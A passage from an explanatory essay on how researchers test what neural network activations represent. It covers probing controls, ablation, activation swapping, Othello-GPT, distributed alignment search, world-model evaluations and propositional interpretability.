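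Another control applies the probe to an *untrained network* with the same architecture but random weights. Random weights scramble the input without destroying much of the information in it, so a probe may do surprisingly well on the untrained network's states. Only the trained network's advantage over the untrained one is evidence of what training produced.

Researchers can also *shuffle the labels* by giving each word an arbitrary one, so that "key" might count as plural and "cabinets" as singular. They then train a new probe on these labels. Nothing connects the words to these labels, so the probe can succeed only by memorising them. If it does well, a probe of the same size might have memorised the real labels too, and researchers should use a simpler one.

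These controls are necessary because activations preserve nearly everything about the input. As Harding notes, a sufficiently powerful probe may learn to do the task itself. If the probe can recover the sentence from an activation vector, it could work out the grammar even if the network never computed it.

### Erasing information

Even with good controls, decoding is merely correlational, as Millière and Buckner put it. Researchers usually test whether a network relies on some information by removing that information and seeing what goes wrong, a method called *ablation*.

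Harding discusses a model that has to continue "The man with the children". Suppose it gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If the model uses information about whether the subject is singular or plural, erasing that information should move both probabilities to about 50%. If the intervention instead leads the model to give "was" 99% and "were" 1%, the model still favors the singular verb, so the intervention has apparently damaged some other information, such as tense.

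Harding therefore requires more than a change in output. Every plausible probe for the property should become less certain, probes for other properties should still give roughly the same outputs, and the system should do worse at its task in the expected way. No experiment can check every possible probe or every other property, so she treats these conditions as an ideal that real experiments approximate, and evidence for representation comes in degrees.

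One common technique is to train a linear probe, remove from the activations whatever it reads, train a new probe on the remainder, and repeat until new probes find nothing. If *w* is a vector of length 1 pointing in the direction that a probe reads, each removal replaces an activation vector *x* with

x′ = x − (w · x)w

Millière and Buckner report a 2022 experiment by Lasri and colleagues in which erasing information about grammatical number directly impaired a model's ability to match verbs to their subjects. They consider this strong evidence that the model used the information.

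The technique can remove too little or too much. Nonlinear probes can sometimes still recover the property after every linear probe has failed, so the network might recover it too. The removed directions may also have carried other information, which would make the damage weaker evidence that the network used the property. To check for this, researchers can remove the same number of randomly chosen directions and compare the results.

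### Swapping activations between inputs

Researchers can also replace a vector from one run of a model with a vector from another. For example, they run the model on "The key to the cabinet" and on "The keys to the cabinet", then copy a vector from the second run into the same place in the first. If the model now continues with "are" instead of "is", something in the copied vector affects its choice of verb.

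Copying the vector transfers everything it carries, so the two inputs should differ only in the property of interest. That is easy to arrange for "key" and "keys", but hard for most properties. Harding adds that the method assumes the model represented the second input correctly. If it had represented "keys" as singular, the swap would insert the wrong value.

She raises two further problems with interventions in general. An edit may push the activations far from any values the network normally produces, and the network's behaviour may then reveal little about how it usually works. Another part of the network may also compensate for the edit, so that information the network normally uses looks unused.

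### Othello-GPT

The Othello experiment mentioned earlier, from *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), used both probes and interventions and made these methods famous. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc may change colour many times, so a list of moves such as "F5, D6, C3" does not directly show what the board looks like.

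Li and colleagues generated 20 million Othello games by choosing legal moves at random. They trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict each move from the moves before it. Its vocabulary was 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. The training data did not specify which squares were next to each other. The model's most probable move was illegal 93.29% of the time before training and 0.01% of the time afterwards.

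Memorisation could not explain this. Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy of the model without any games that began with it, which removed a quarter of all possible games. The new copy still chose illegal moves only 0.02% of the time on games it could not have seen.

Nonlinear probes read the board from the trained network's activations with an error rate of 1.7%. The same kind of probe had an error rate of about 26% on an untrained network. This comparison matters because a powerful enough probe could compute the board from any record of the moves, but these probes were accurate only on the trained network.

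To test whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues edited its activations. They would pick a square with, say, a white disc, and adjust the activations in small steps until the probe reported a black one:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

Here L is the probe's penalty measured against the edited board, and α sets the size of each step. The researchers repeated the edit at each later layer because those layers also use activations that the first edit had not changed.

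Changing one disc changes which moves are legal. If the edited board allowed ten moves, Li and colleagues compared them with the ten moves to which the edited model gave the highest probability. They counted as errors both the illegal moves among the model's ten and the legal moves missing from them. Across 1,000 cases, the edited model averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the unedited model's predictions scored against the same edited boards.

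In another 1,000 cases, the edited board was one that legal play could never produce. The average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. No such boards appeared in the training data, so the model could not have learned the right moves for each one separately. It seems to have applied a general procedure to whatever board its activations encoded.

Linear probes had error rates above 20% at every layer, and Li and colleagues concluded that the model's encoding of the board was essentially nonlinear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the probes had been trained to detect the wrong feature. The model records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than whether it is black or white. This is convenient because the rule for a legal move is then the same for both players. A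 linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" was up to 99.6% accurate, compared with about 75% for "black", "white" and "empty". So when a probe fails, the information may still be present in a form that researchers have not thought to test for.

The simpler encoding also made the board state easier to edit. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine" direction to the activations to turn an opponent's disc into the current player's, and the average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10. They could also erase a disc by adding the "empty" direction. Late in a game, the model often computed the legal moves before it had computed the whole board, so the board state did not explain everything the model did.

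In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models of different kinds on Othello. The models learned similar features of the board, which suggests that the original result was not specific to one network.

### Colour, space and time

Other early studies looked for similar structure in models trained on ordinary language. In 2021, Abdou and colleagues compared activations in the language model BERT with a standard three-dimensional colour space and found a partial match. Li and colleagues cite this work.

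In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Llama 2 models the names of places, historical figures and works of art. Linear probes could estimate the latitude and longitude of a place, or the date associated with a person or work, from the models' activations. A probe could achieve some of this accuracy by learning roughly where each country is and identifying which country a name belongs to, so good estimates do not prove that the models store a position for each city.

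These results are mainly evidence that the models' states carry information. They count against the view that a model learns nothing from text except which words go together. The evidence that the models use this information is much weaker than it is for Othello-GPT, where editing the model's internal representation of the board changed its predicted moves to fit the edited board.

### Keeping track of probabilities

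A system's observations usually don't settle what situation it is in, the way a list of Othello moves settles the state of the board, so the best it can do is give each possibility a probability. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in Their Residual Stream* (2024), Adam Shai and colleagues tested whether a language model's activations encode such probabilities.

They trained a small model on symbols produced by a random process with three hidden states. At each step the process emits a symbol and either moves to another state or stays where it is. Someone who sees only the symbols cannot tell which state the process is in, but if they know its rules, they can update a probability for each state. If *bᵢ* is the probability of state *i* before symbol *x* appears, the probability of state *j* afterwards is

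b′ⱼ = Σᵢ bᵢTᵢⱼ(x) / Σᵢ Σₖ bᵢTᵢₖ(x)

where Tᵢⱼ(x) is the probability that a process in state *i* emits *x* and moves to state *j*. The three probabilities add up to 1, so we can plot them as a point inside a triangle. Different sequences of symbols lead to different points, and together these points form an intricate fractal pattern.

Shai and colleagues found that a linear function of the model's activations reproduced the fractal. They also studied a process in which two histories can give the same probabilities for the next symbol but different probabilities for later ones. The activations distinguished such histories, although the model was trained only to predict the next symbol.

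In this work a "belief state" is a set of probabilities, and having one does not mean taking anything to be true. The main result comes from fitting a function to activations, which is a kind of probing. The model's good predictions suggest that it uses the probabilities, but the fit alone does not show this.

### Searching for the right directions

Othello-GPT's board was hard to find partly because no single neuron stood for a square. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced *distributed alignment search*, a method for cases like this. It starts with a hypothesis about the steps a network goes through and searches for the part of the activations that plays the role of each step.

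They illustrate the problem with a tiny network that computes "and". Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are each 1 for true or 0 for false, and it has two neurons:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

It answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1.

To test whether h₁ stores the first input, we can run the network on (0, 1) but set h₁ to 0.60, its value when the input is (1, 1). If h₁ stored the first input, the network should now behave as though both inputs were true. Instead, the total is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the network outputs "false".

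The network stores the first input across both neurons. The combination 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ equals x₁, apart from rounding. If we swap the value of that combination and leave the perpendicular direction unchanged, the total becomes 1.88 and the answer is "true".

For a larger network, distributed alignment search finds such combinations automatically. It learns a rotation R of the activations, swaps some of the rotated dimensions between two inputs, and rotates back:

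h′ = R⁻¹(P₀Rh₁ + P₁Rh₂)

In this formula, h₁ and h₂ are now the whole activation vectors for the two inputs, P₁ selects the dimensions to swap, and P₀ selects the rest. An algorithm adjusts R, keeping the network's weights fixed, to make the network's answers after a swap match those the hypothesis predicts. The proportion of answers that match is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score means that every intervention has the same effect on the network as on the hypothesised algorithm.

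Geiger and colleagues applied the method to a network that received two pairs of objects and had to answer "true" if the objects were equal in both pairs or unequal in both pairs, and "false" otherwise. For example, the answer is "true" for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D), but "false" for (A, B, C, C). They hypothesised that the network first checks whether the objects in each pair are equal and then compares the two results. With suitable settings, the search found a perfect match in the first layer, whereas searching through groups of individual neurons had reached only 60%. The rival hypothesis that the network stores the identity of the first object scored about 50%, no better than chance.

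A perfect score can still be misleading about which information is stored. In a second experiment, Geiger and colleagues trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, such as whether "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies "A man is talking to someone in a car". They found a set of dimensions that appeared to encode whether one word entails the other, but they could split those dimensions almost perfectly into one part for each word. The network seemed to be storing the two words there, not the relation between them. They could not split the equality network's encoding of "equal" in this way.

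Other researchers have extended the method. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) adapted it to a language model called Alpaca and had the search also learn how many dimensions to swap. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a general form in which any learned reversible function can replace the rotation. Some of the transformed dimensions stand for the steps of the hypothesised algorithm, and the rest hold activity that doesn't affect behaviour.

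### Why a search can succeed with any network

Geiger and colleagues found that the search could sometimes succeed when it should have failed. They ran it on networks with random weights that could not do the equality task. The search failed on small networks, but when they made the hidden layer far larger than the input, the score rose above chance. A large enough random network contains so many accidental patterns that the search can find some that raise the score.

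Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this problem becomes extreme if the map from activations to algorithm can be any reversible function. Under certain assumptions, some such map gives a perfect match between *any* network that performs a task and *any* algorithm for that task. The main assumptions are:

- The network has a countable set of possible inputs, as it does when they are strings of text.
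- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
- At every layer, some pattern of activations would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the steps of the algorithm in order.

Roughly speaking, if every input produces different activations, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from them and return what the algorithm would have computed. After a swap, the map can set the activations to whatever values make the rest of the network produce the answer expected from the algorithm. The map then performs the computation that the hypothesis attributes to the network.

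The proof shows only that such a map exists, not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples. But Sutter and colleagues did learn some in experiments. They used sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", which a model should continue with "Juana". The hypothesis was that the model records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA, and uses this to choose the name. A powerful nonlinear map gave a 100% match between this hypothesis and language models with random weights, even though those models could not do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

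The same difficulty arises with probes, since a complicated probe can compute the information itself instead of reading it from the network's state. Requiring the map to be linear avoids this problem, but then the test assumes that networks encode information linearly. Many features, including Othello-GPT's board, seem to be encoded linearly, but there is evidence that some are not. If we allow nonlinear maps to find those features, we have no principled way to decide how complicated a map can be before a match stops being informative.

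Intervention alone may not establish that a system uses the information attributed to its state. If an edit changes the output, the edited activations affect the output, but they may not carry the content that the researcher attributes to them. The original Othello edits are open to some suspicion for this reason, because they relied on nonlinear probes. Nanda and colleagues' edits are more convincing because they only added a fixed direction to the activations.

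### Safeguards in later work

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, respond directly to Sutter and colleagues' result. They gave language models short texts such as "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green", and used distributed alignment search to find a small set of directions that controls which of the two colours the model reports. They took several precautions:

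- They allowed only linear maps, and in the main test four directions at most were enough to control the answer.
- They swapped randomly chosen directions for comparison, and also measured how far a cruder swap could change the answer. They credited the search only with its advantage over these.
- They trained one set of directions to control the colour the model reports and another to control what it infers from the colour under a sorting rule. The set trained on inference changed the model's conclusions largely independently of its reports.
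- They tested whether directions found with one kind of text also worked with others, for example with a character's belief or with yesterday's colour in place of a painting. The directions mostly did carry over, in models from three unrelated families.

The transfer between kinds of text is especially hard to explain as overfitting, because a map that relied on a quirk of the texts about paintings would not be expected to work for beliefs. However, the three models are small by current standards, with about 3 billion parameters each.

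Probes and alignment searches also share a limitation that Othello-GPT illustrates, which is that researchers have to guess in advance what to look for. *Sparse autoencoders* avoid this by learning a large set of directions *dₖ* without any labels, and rewriting each activation vector as a sum of a few of them:

h ≈ Σₖ fₖdₖ

Most of the numbers fₖ are zero for any given input. Researchers look at which inputs make each one large and try to work out what the corresponding direction stands for. In *circuit tracing*, they also estimate how such features affect one another as the model produces an answer.

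Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic applied circuit tracing to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial chatbot model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The prompt didn't mention Texas, but they found features associated with Texas that contributed to the answer "Austin". When they replaced these with California features from a similar prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

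This experiment is a stricter test of whether the model uses a state than ablation is, because a damaged network might give any wrong answer, but this model gave the one that was right for California. Tracing builds a simplified substitute for parts of the model, so Lindsey and colleagues checked their findings by intervening on the model itself. They reported that tracing gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

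## Deciding what a state represents and whether it can be wrong

Lindsey and colleagues found Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that carried information the model used. But these features could have been about Texas itself, the word "Texas", or what people tend to write in texts that mention Texas.

### The city, the word or the text

Suppose a pattern of activations appears when a model processes passages about Paris. If researchers replace it with the matching pattern for Rome, the model writes "Italy" instead of "France". The pattern could represent the city, the word "Paris", or what a writer would be likely to say next. Researchers would have trouble telling these apart with a probe, because passages about the city usually contain the word and continue in predictable ways. The swap doesn't distinguish them either, since we would expect "Italy" in all three cases.

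Whether a state is wrong depends on what it represents. For example, a language model continuing a blog post by someone who thinks the Eiffel Tower is in Rome might have a state that places the tower in Rome. That state is false if it represents where the tower is, but correct if it represents what the writer will say.

Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, argues that language models represent text. He compares them to maps and scientific models, and concludes that what a map represents depends on norms of appropriate use, which its makers or an established practice can set. He argues that the user's intention cannot determine what a map represents, because a map of Lisbon still represents Lisbon when a tourist tries to find her way around Brussels with it. Resemblance does not determine it either, since a bad map of Lisbon may look little like the city.

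He then considers a model that continues "Venus is a" with "planet". The output could stand for a kind of astronomical object or for an English word. Ruyant favours the word, for reasons he admits are debatable:

- Many tokens are fragments, such as the "und", "es" and "ired" into which some models cut "undesired". A fragment can stand for part of a word, but not for part of the thing the word refers to.
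- Developers train the models on texts. If they had wanted a model of the world, they would have used data about the world, as chemists use data about molecules.
- The developers themselves call the products models of language.

Ruyant concludes that a language model represents "a certain class of appropriate linguistic production", with its makers deciding what is appropriate. He doesn't think models simply represent a language such as English, because they also contain facts that aren't part of the language, such as astronomers' decision in 2006 to stop counting Pluto as a planet, and because developers filter the training texts and then train the models to be helpful. On his view, someone who chats with a model is taking part in a fiction about how such a conversation would go, and a model that makes up a fact doesn't misrepresent the world, because it wasn't representing the world.

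Ruyant's conclusion is about what a whole model represents for its users, so it does not settle what a pattern of activations inside the model represents. His reasons are also weaker when applied to internal states. Later layers combine information from the fragments of a word, and a product's name seems unlikely to affect what its activations are about. The argument from training is stronger, but Ruyant includes factual constraints among those that make a text appropriate. If an appropriate answer about Venus usually has to be true of Venus, training may favour states because they carry information about Venus, as Coelho Mollo and Millière argue.

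### What could tell the candidates apart

Experiments can rule out some candidates for what a state represents. Researchers can refer to Paris without using its name, as in "the French capital", or use the name for a different place, as in "Paris, Texas". If a pattern appears in the first case but not the second, it does not represent the word "Paris".

It is harder to tell whether a state represents the city or text about the city. One test is to have the model continue a blog post by someone who thinks the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. If the model writes "Rome" while the state still places the tower in Paris, the state is not tracking what this writer will say. But it might be tracking what a well-informed writer would say, which almost always agrees with the facts. As with the frog that snaps at flies and bees, correlations alone cannot show which of these the state represents. The answer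 depends on the state's function, which depends on whether training rewarded true answers or only likely ones.

The answer can also differ between states in the same model. Some states have purely linguistic functions, such as tracking whether a subject is plural. Ruyant cites work by Manning and colleagues, who found that distances between words' vectors in the language model BERT matched the distances between those words in linguists' diagrams of the sentence. States like these are probably about language, even if other states in the model are about things in the world, such as Paris.

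### How far internal structure narrows the options

In all these tests, a researcher supplies the candidate contents, which invites the old objection that a network's states mean nothing until someone outside decodes them. In *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, Francesco Lässig tries to measure how far the network's own structure determines the meaning of its states. He defines the ambiguity of a representation R as H(I | R), the uncertainty that remains about its interpretation I once we know R. By this measure, the bit string that could be a JPEG or an MP3 is highly ambiguous.

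Lässig trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits. Each had ten output neurons, one for each digit. He shuffled these neurons and tried to work out which digit each stood for from the network's weights alone:

1. Each output neuron has 50 incoming connections, so its weights form a vector *w*. For every pair of neurons, he computed the similarity of their vectors, wᵢ · wⱼ / (|wᵢ||wⱼ|), which gave a ten-by-ten table.
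2. He averaged the tables of five networks in which he knew each neuron's digit.
3. For each of ten other networks, he tried all 3,628,800 possible orders of the neurons and chose the one whose table came closest to the average.

The method relies on patterns of similarity. For example, the neuron for 4 might resemble the neuron for 9 more than the neuron for 0. With only two neurons, the method can do no better than chance, because the first is exactly as similar to the second as the second is to the first. The method became more accurate, relative to chance, as Lässig used more neurons.

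The results depended heavily on how he had trained the networks. With ordinary training, the method identified 38% of the neurons correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. He trained other networks with *dropout*, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training so that the network cannot rely too much on any of them, and for these the method was right every time. The uncertainty about a neuron's digit starts at log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits. It fell to zero for the dropout networks, but for the others the 38% accuracy guarantees only that it fell to about 2.92 bits or less. Yet both kinds of network recognised digits about equally well.

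Lässig considers the objection that his matching procedure is itself an outside decoder. He replies that the procedure finds structure in the networks instead of imposing a convention on them. He adds that a reference table made from networks with one arrangement of hidden layers also works well for networks with a different arrangement.

This is a good answer to the claim that all decodings are equally legitimate, but it does not show that structure alone gives the neurons their content. The reference networks came with labels, so a match shows that a neuron has the same place in its network as the neurons labelled "4" have in theirs. If ten spoken sounds resembled one another in the same pattern as the ten digits, the same table would fit a network that recognised the sounds. Lässig acknowledges that he measured ambiguity given a context, which includes the type of data and what the decoder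 is looking for. He hopes that a decoder could infer the context too. One did distinguish networks trained on digits from those trained on pictures of clothing 99.8% of the time, but it had only two options and had learned them from labelled examples.

The ordinary networks are also a problem for the idea that a state has definite content only if internal structure determines it. Their output neurons respond to digits as reliably as those of the dropout networks, and most theories would give them equally definite content. Lässig's method uses only the weights, which stay the same from one picture to the next, so it can identify the neuron for 4 but can't detect when the network mistakes a 9 for a 4.

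### Testing for misrepresentation

Millière and Buckner describe a test for mistakes of this kind, using the example of grammatical number. Suppose a model continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are", and researchers have already found the activations it uses to match verbs to subjects. The test has three steps:

1. Apply the probe to the activations for this sentence, to see whether it reads "plural" although the subject is singular.
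2. If it does, shift the activations until the probe reads "singular", leaving other information as it was.
3. Check whether the model now continues with "is".

If it does, the original activations probably carried the wrong value, and that value caused the wrong verb. If the probe had read "singular" from the start, the mistake would have to come from elsewhere, such as a later layer that failed to use the information properly.

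Each step can give a misleading result. A probe that is right 90% of the time will sometimes read "plural" when the model has encoded "singular". Researchers therefore need to show, over many sentences, that the probe reads the wrong value more often when the model chooses the wrong verb than when it chooses the right one. As with other interventions, changing the state too much might make the model produce "is" regardless of what caused the error.

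Even a perfect result would not show by itself that the state was wrong. The state might represent the number of the *nearest* noun. "Cabinets" is plural, so the state would then be correct, and the model's mistake would be using it to choose the verb. The three steps would give the same results. Other sentences can help rule this out, because if the state usually matches the subject's number when another noun comes between subject and verb, it does not represent the nearest noun's number. But someone could still propose that it represents "a plural subject, or a singular subject followed by a distracting plural noun", and then it would never be wrong.

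To exclude such contents, we need a theory of what the state is supposed to track. Millière and Buckner appeal to function, saying that training preserved the state because information about the subject's number helped the model predict verbs. Without such a standard, they argue, we cannot tell from the experiment whether a state misrepresents something or merely has an effect.

Grammatical number is an easy case because everyone can agree that the standard concerns language. The blog post about the Eiffel Tower is harder. Researchers might find a state that encodes "Rome" and change it to "Paris", after which the model writes "Paris". The change corrects a mistake if the state represents where the tower is, but introduces one if the state represents what the blogger would say.

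### A patchwork of rules in Othello-GPT

So far the question has been whether one state is right or wrong about one thing. Researchers often say that a network has a *world model* when it has learned a structure whose many parts must fit together, such as a map or a board. Millière and Buckner define a minimal world model as a representation that preserves the structure of the system's environment and affects the system's behaviour, and they think Othello-GPT plausibly qualifies. They also ask whether a world model should be coherent as a whole. The evidence that networks meet this further requirement is less favourable.

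Researchers who traced the network's computations in 2024 found many separate rules, each tied to a small part of the board. For example, if a player has just moved to A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4, one rule pushes the network towards recording B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This rule does not apply elsewhere on the board, and it sometimes gives the wrong result, which later layers usually correct. The researchers' best guess was that the network has only a large collection of such rules and no general procedure for working out the board, though they could not rule out that it had both.

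This need not count against the claim that the network represents the board. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so it cannot replay a game of up to 60 moves one at a time, and many local checks in parallel may be close to the best it can do. A conventional program for finding legal moves would also look like a long series of local checks to someone who saw only the processor. The network uses these checks to compute the board state, but whether that state represents the board depends on how well it tracks the board and how the network uses it.

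### Testing whether a model has recovered its world

A model can choose legal moves almost every time without keeping track of the situation. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all the columns are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because a column is rarely full.

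They therefore look further ahead than the next move. Their tests apply to any world with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them:

- *Compression*: if two sequences lead to the same state, the model should allow the same continuations after both.
- *Distinction*: if two sequences lead to different states, the model should allow different continuations, and they should be the right ones. Precision is the proportion of the model's distinctions that are real, and recall is the proportion of real distinctions that the model makes.

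They trained models on turn-by-turn directions for journeys between the pickup and drop-off points of taxi rides in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections. Some models learned from shortest routes, some from routes that were shortest once the researchers had randomly altered the street lengths, and some from random wanderings. Almost every turn the models proposed was legal, and probes could read the current intersection from their activations at least 91% of the time. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new journeys. The new tests gave a different picture, and they also separated two versions of Othello-GPT that Li and colleagues had trained:

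| Training data | Compression | Distinction (precision) | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Taxi, altered street lengths | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Taxi, random wanderings | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Othello, random legal games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each taxi model's directions. Even the best model's map had streets running in impossible directions and nonexistent flyovers. When they added random errors to correct directions, matching the model's error rate, the map those directions implied was much closer to the real one, so the model's mistakes were not just occasional slips.

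The faults had practical effects when the researchers forced detours by replacing some of each model's turns with other legal ones. When each turn had a 10% chance of replacement, the model trained on shortest routes completed only 8% of its journeys legally, while the model trained on random wanderings still completed nearly all of them.

The compression test helps distinguish a state that represents an intersection from one that represents the directions so far. A state that represents an intersection should have the same effects whichever route led there, whereas a state that represents the directions may not. The taxi models' low scores are therefore some evidence that they were partly tracking sequences of directions. But the test is strict, because a pair of routes counts as a failure if even one of 30 continuations sampled after one route includes a turn to which the model gives a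 probability of 1% or less after the other.

Millière and Buckner cite this study and the patchwork finding as evidence that Othello-GPT lacks a coherent model of the board. The study's scores support that conclusion only for the version trained on championship games. The version trained on random games, which made Othello-GPT famous, scored almost perfectly, so a patchwork of local rules can produce coherent behaviour.

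*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) revisits the taxi model by intervening on its activations, and finds that the model does use an internal map to navigate. It argues that modelling a world takes more than recovering a map, and that neither good behaviour nor an accurate representation is enough to show that a system does so. A wrong turn may therefore have a cause other than a wrong map, just as a driver with an accurate map can lose track of where she is on it.

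Other recent work supports Vafa and colleagues' warning that ordinary success can hide serious faults. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tested models trained on board-game records against opponents designed to expose their errors, starting from 1,000 openings for each model. Against most models, at least one opponent succeeded close to 100% of the time.

These failures are evidence that a model has not recovered the rules of its world, but they are weaker evidence that its states represent nothing. A person's mental map of Manhattan may also contain streets that could not fit together, and including a flyover that does not exist is a mistake only if the map is about Manhattan.

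### Kepler's orbits and Newton's forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) use a more demanding test. They train a model further on a small amount of data for a new task and see how it generalises. If the model has learned the structure of its world, it should use that structure to fill in what the new data leave out.

Their main example is planetary motion. Johannes Kepler discovered that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on the masses of the sun and the planet and the distance between them:

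F = Gm₁m₂ / r²

Vafa and colleagues trained a model on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect). When they trained it further to predict the force on each planet, its predictions were poor. They searched for the formula that best fitted the predicted forces and got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, none of which resembled Newton's. For one sample, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not involve distance. The same search recovered Newton's law every time from the predictions of a comparison system that was given the true masses, velocities and positions.

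They ran a similar test on Othello. They labelled each board 0 or 1 at random, trained models on a few of the labels and checked whether sequences of moves that reached the same board received the same prediction. A language model already trained on Othello scored 0.70, no better than the 0.71 of a network that started from random weights. The models already trained on Othello tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. So perhaps some of their states represent the set of legal moves rather than the position of every disc.

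But a model may represent something and still not use it when learning a new task. Editing Othello-GPT's record of the board changes its moves, regardless of which features the model relies on in further training. The test shows what a model generalises from, which matters to anyone who hopes it will discover scientific laws, but it is only indirect evidence of what the model's states represent.

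In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the planetary model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own token. The tokens began with random vectors, so the model started with no information about which intervals were close together in space. After training, a linear probe could recover the coordinates only roughly (R² of about 0.86), and a circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud. With positions represented this imprecisely, the model could hardly compute a force that depends on distance.

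Liu and colleagues trained new models that received the coordinates as ordinary numbers, with a little random noise added during training to keep small errors from building up. They then varied how many past positions a model could use. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, the probes recovered the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well. Two positions are enough in principle to predict the next one, because in Newton's theory it depends only on the planet's current position and velocity.

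These results come only from probes, and from a simpler set of orbits than Vafa and colleagues used. Still, they suggest that a model can fail a test for Newton's laws because it has learned something else that is coherent. The models with 100 positions predicted orbits more accurately than those with two. If their states represent ellipses, those states are not about forces and so are not mistaken about them.

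## Telling a belief from a representation that is merely used

A network can represent something as true and use that representation without believing it. Suppose a pattern of activations represents a cup as red and affects what a language model writes. The model may believe the cup is red, but it may instead be supposing so for the sake of argument, treating a red cup as a goal, or tracking what a character thinks. Steele, Wen and Han (2026) report in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* that capable models can keep a character's belief separate from the facts.

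Someone who believes that the cup is red takes this to be true and relies on it in reasoning and action. If they want the red cup, they will reach for this one, and if they think all the red cups are dirty, they will wash it first. The belief is also fairly stable. They won't give it up just because someone rephrases the question, though they may if they learn that the room has a red light.

Believing, supposing and wanting are *propositional attitudes*, or stances towards a proposition, and different attitudes to the same proposition can have very different consequences. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) points out that it matters a great deal whether an AI system believes that an earthquake has happened or has an earthquake as its goal. Either system could have a state that represents an earthquake.

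### A log of a system's thoughts

Chalmers uses the term *propositional interpretability* for explaining what a system does by working out its propositional attitudes. Knowing which concepts are active is not enough to identify these attitudes, because a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans".

He proposes a concrete challenge, which he calls *thought logging*. Researchers would build a program that takes the facts about a system's computations, along with relevant facts about its surroundings, and lists the system's attitudes over time. His example is a system playing chess, whose log might contain these entries:

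- Goal: to win the game
- Judgement, with credence 0.8: moving the queen to f8 will win
- Goal: to move the queen to f8
- Action: the queen moves to f8

A *credence* is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. The goal and the judgement recorded in the log together explain the move. If the judgement were only a supposition, the system would have no reason to make the move.

No log of a system's attitudes could be complete. Anyone who believes that the cup is red arguably also believes that the cup is red or the moon is cheese, and endlessly many similar things. Chalmers suggests that a log might include only *occurrent* attitudes, which are active at the time. People also have *dispositional* beliefs, which they keep even while asleep, such as the belief that Paris is the capital of France. In a neural network, occurrent attitudes would be in the activations and dispositional ones in the weights.

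The idea goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1974 imagined trying to work out what a man called Karl believes, desires and means from all the physical facts about him. Lewis did not consider this a practical task, because nobody knows all the physical facts about a person, but researchers come close to knowing them for a neural network.

Existing methods produce only fragments of a log. Sparse autoencoders can list active concepts, but they mostly don't show how those concepts combine into propositions. Chalmers describes a partial solution by Feng and colleagues, who trained one probe to find names, another to find countries and a third to detect which name goes with which country. Together the probes could recover the proposition that Greg lives in Italy. But researchers had to choose the kinds of proposition in advance, and probes like these don't distinguish beliefs from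 goals. A model's written reasoning consists of sentences and may mention goals and probabilities, but it can leave out or misstate what led to the answer.

### Bets, forecasts and looking inside

One can often find out what people believe by offering them bets. Someone who would rather have a dollar if it rains than a dollar if it snows presumably thinks rain is more likely. To measure a credence more exactly, we can pay people for forecasts. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe a rule that pays a forecaster who announces probability *x* an amount of 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − x² if it does not. If the forecaster's real credence is *p*, the payment they should expect is

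p[1 − (1 − x)²] + (1 − p)[1 − x²]

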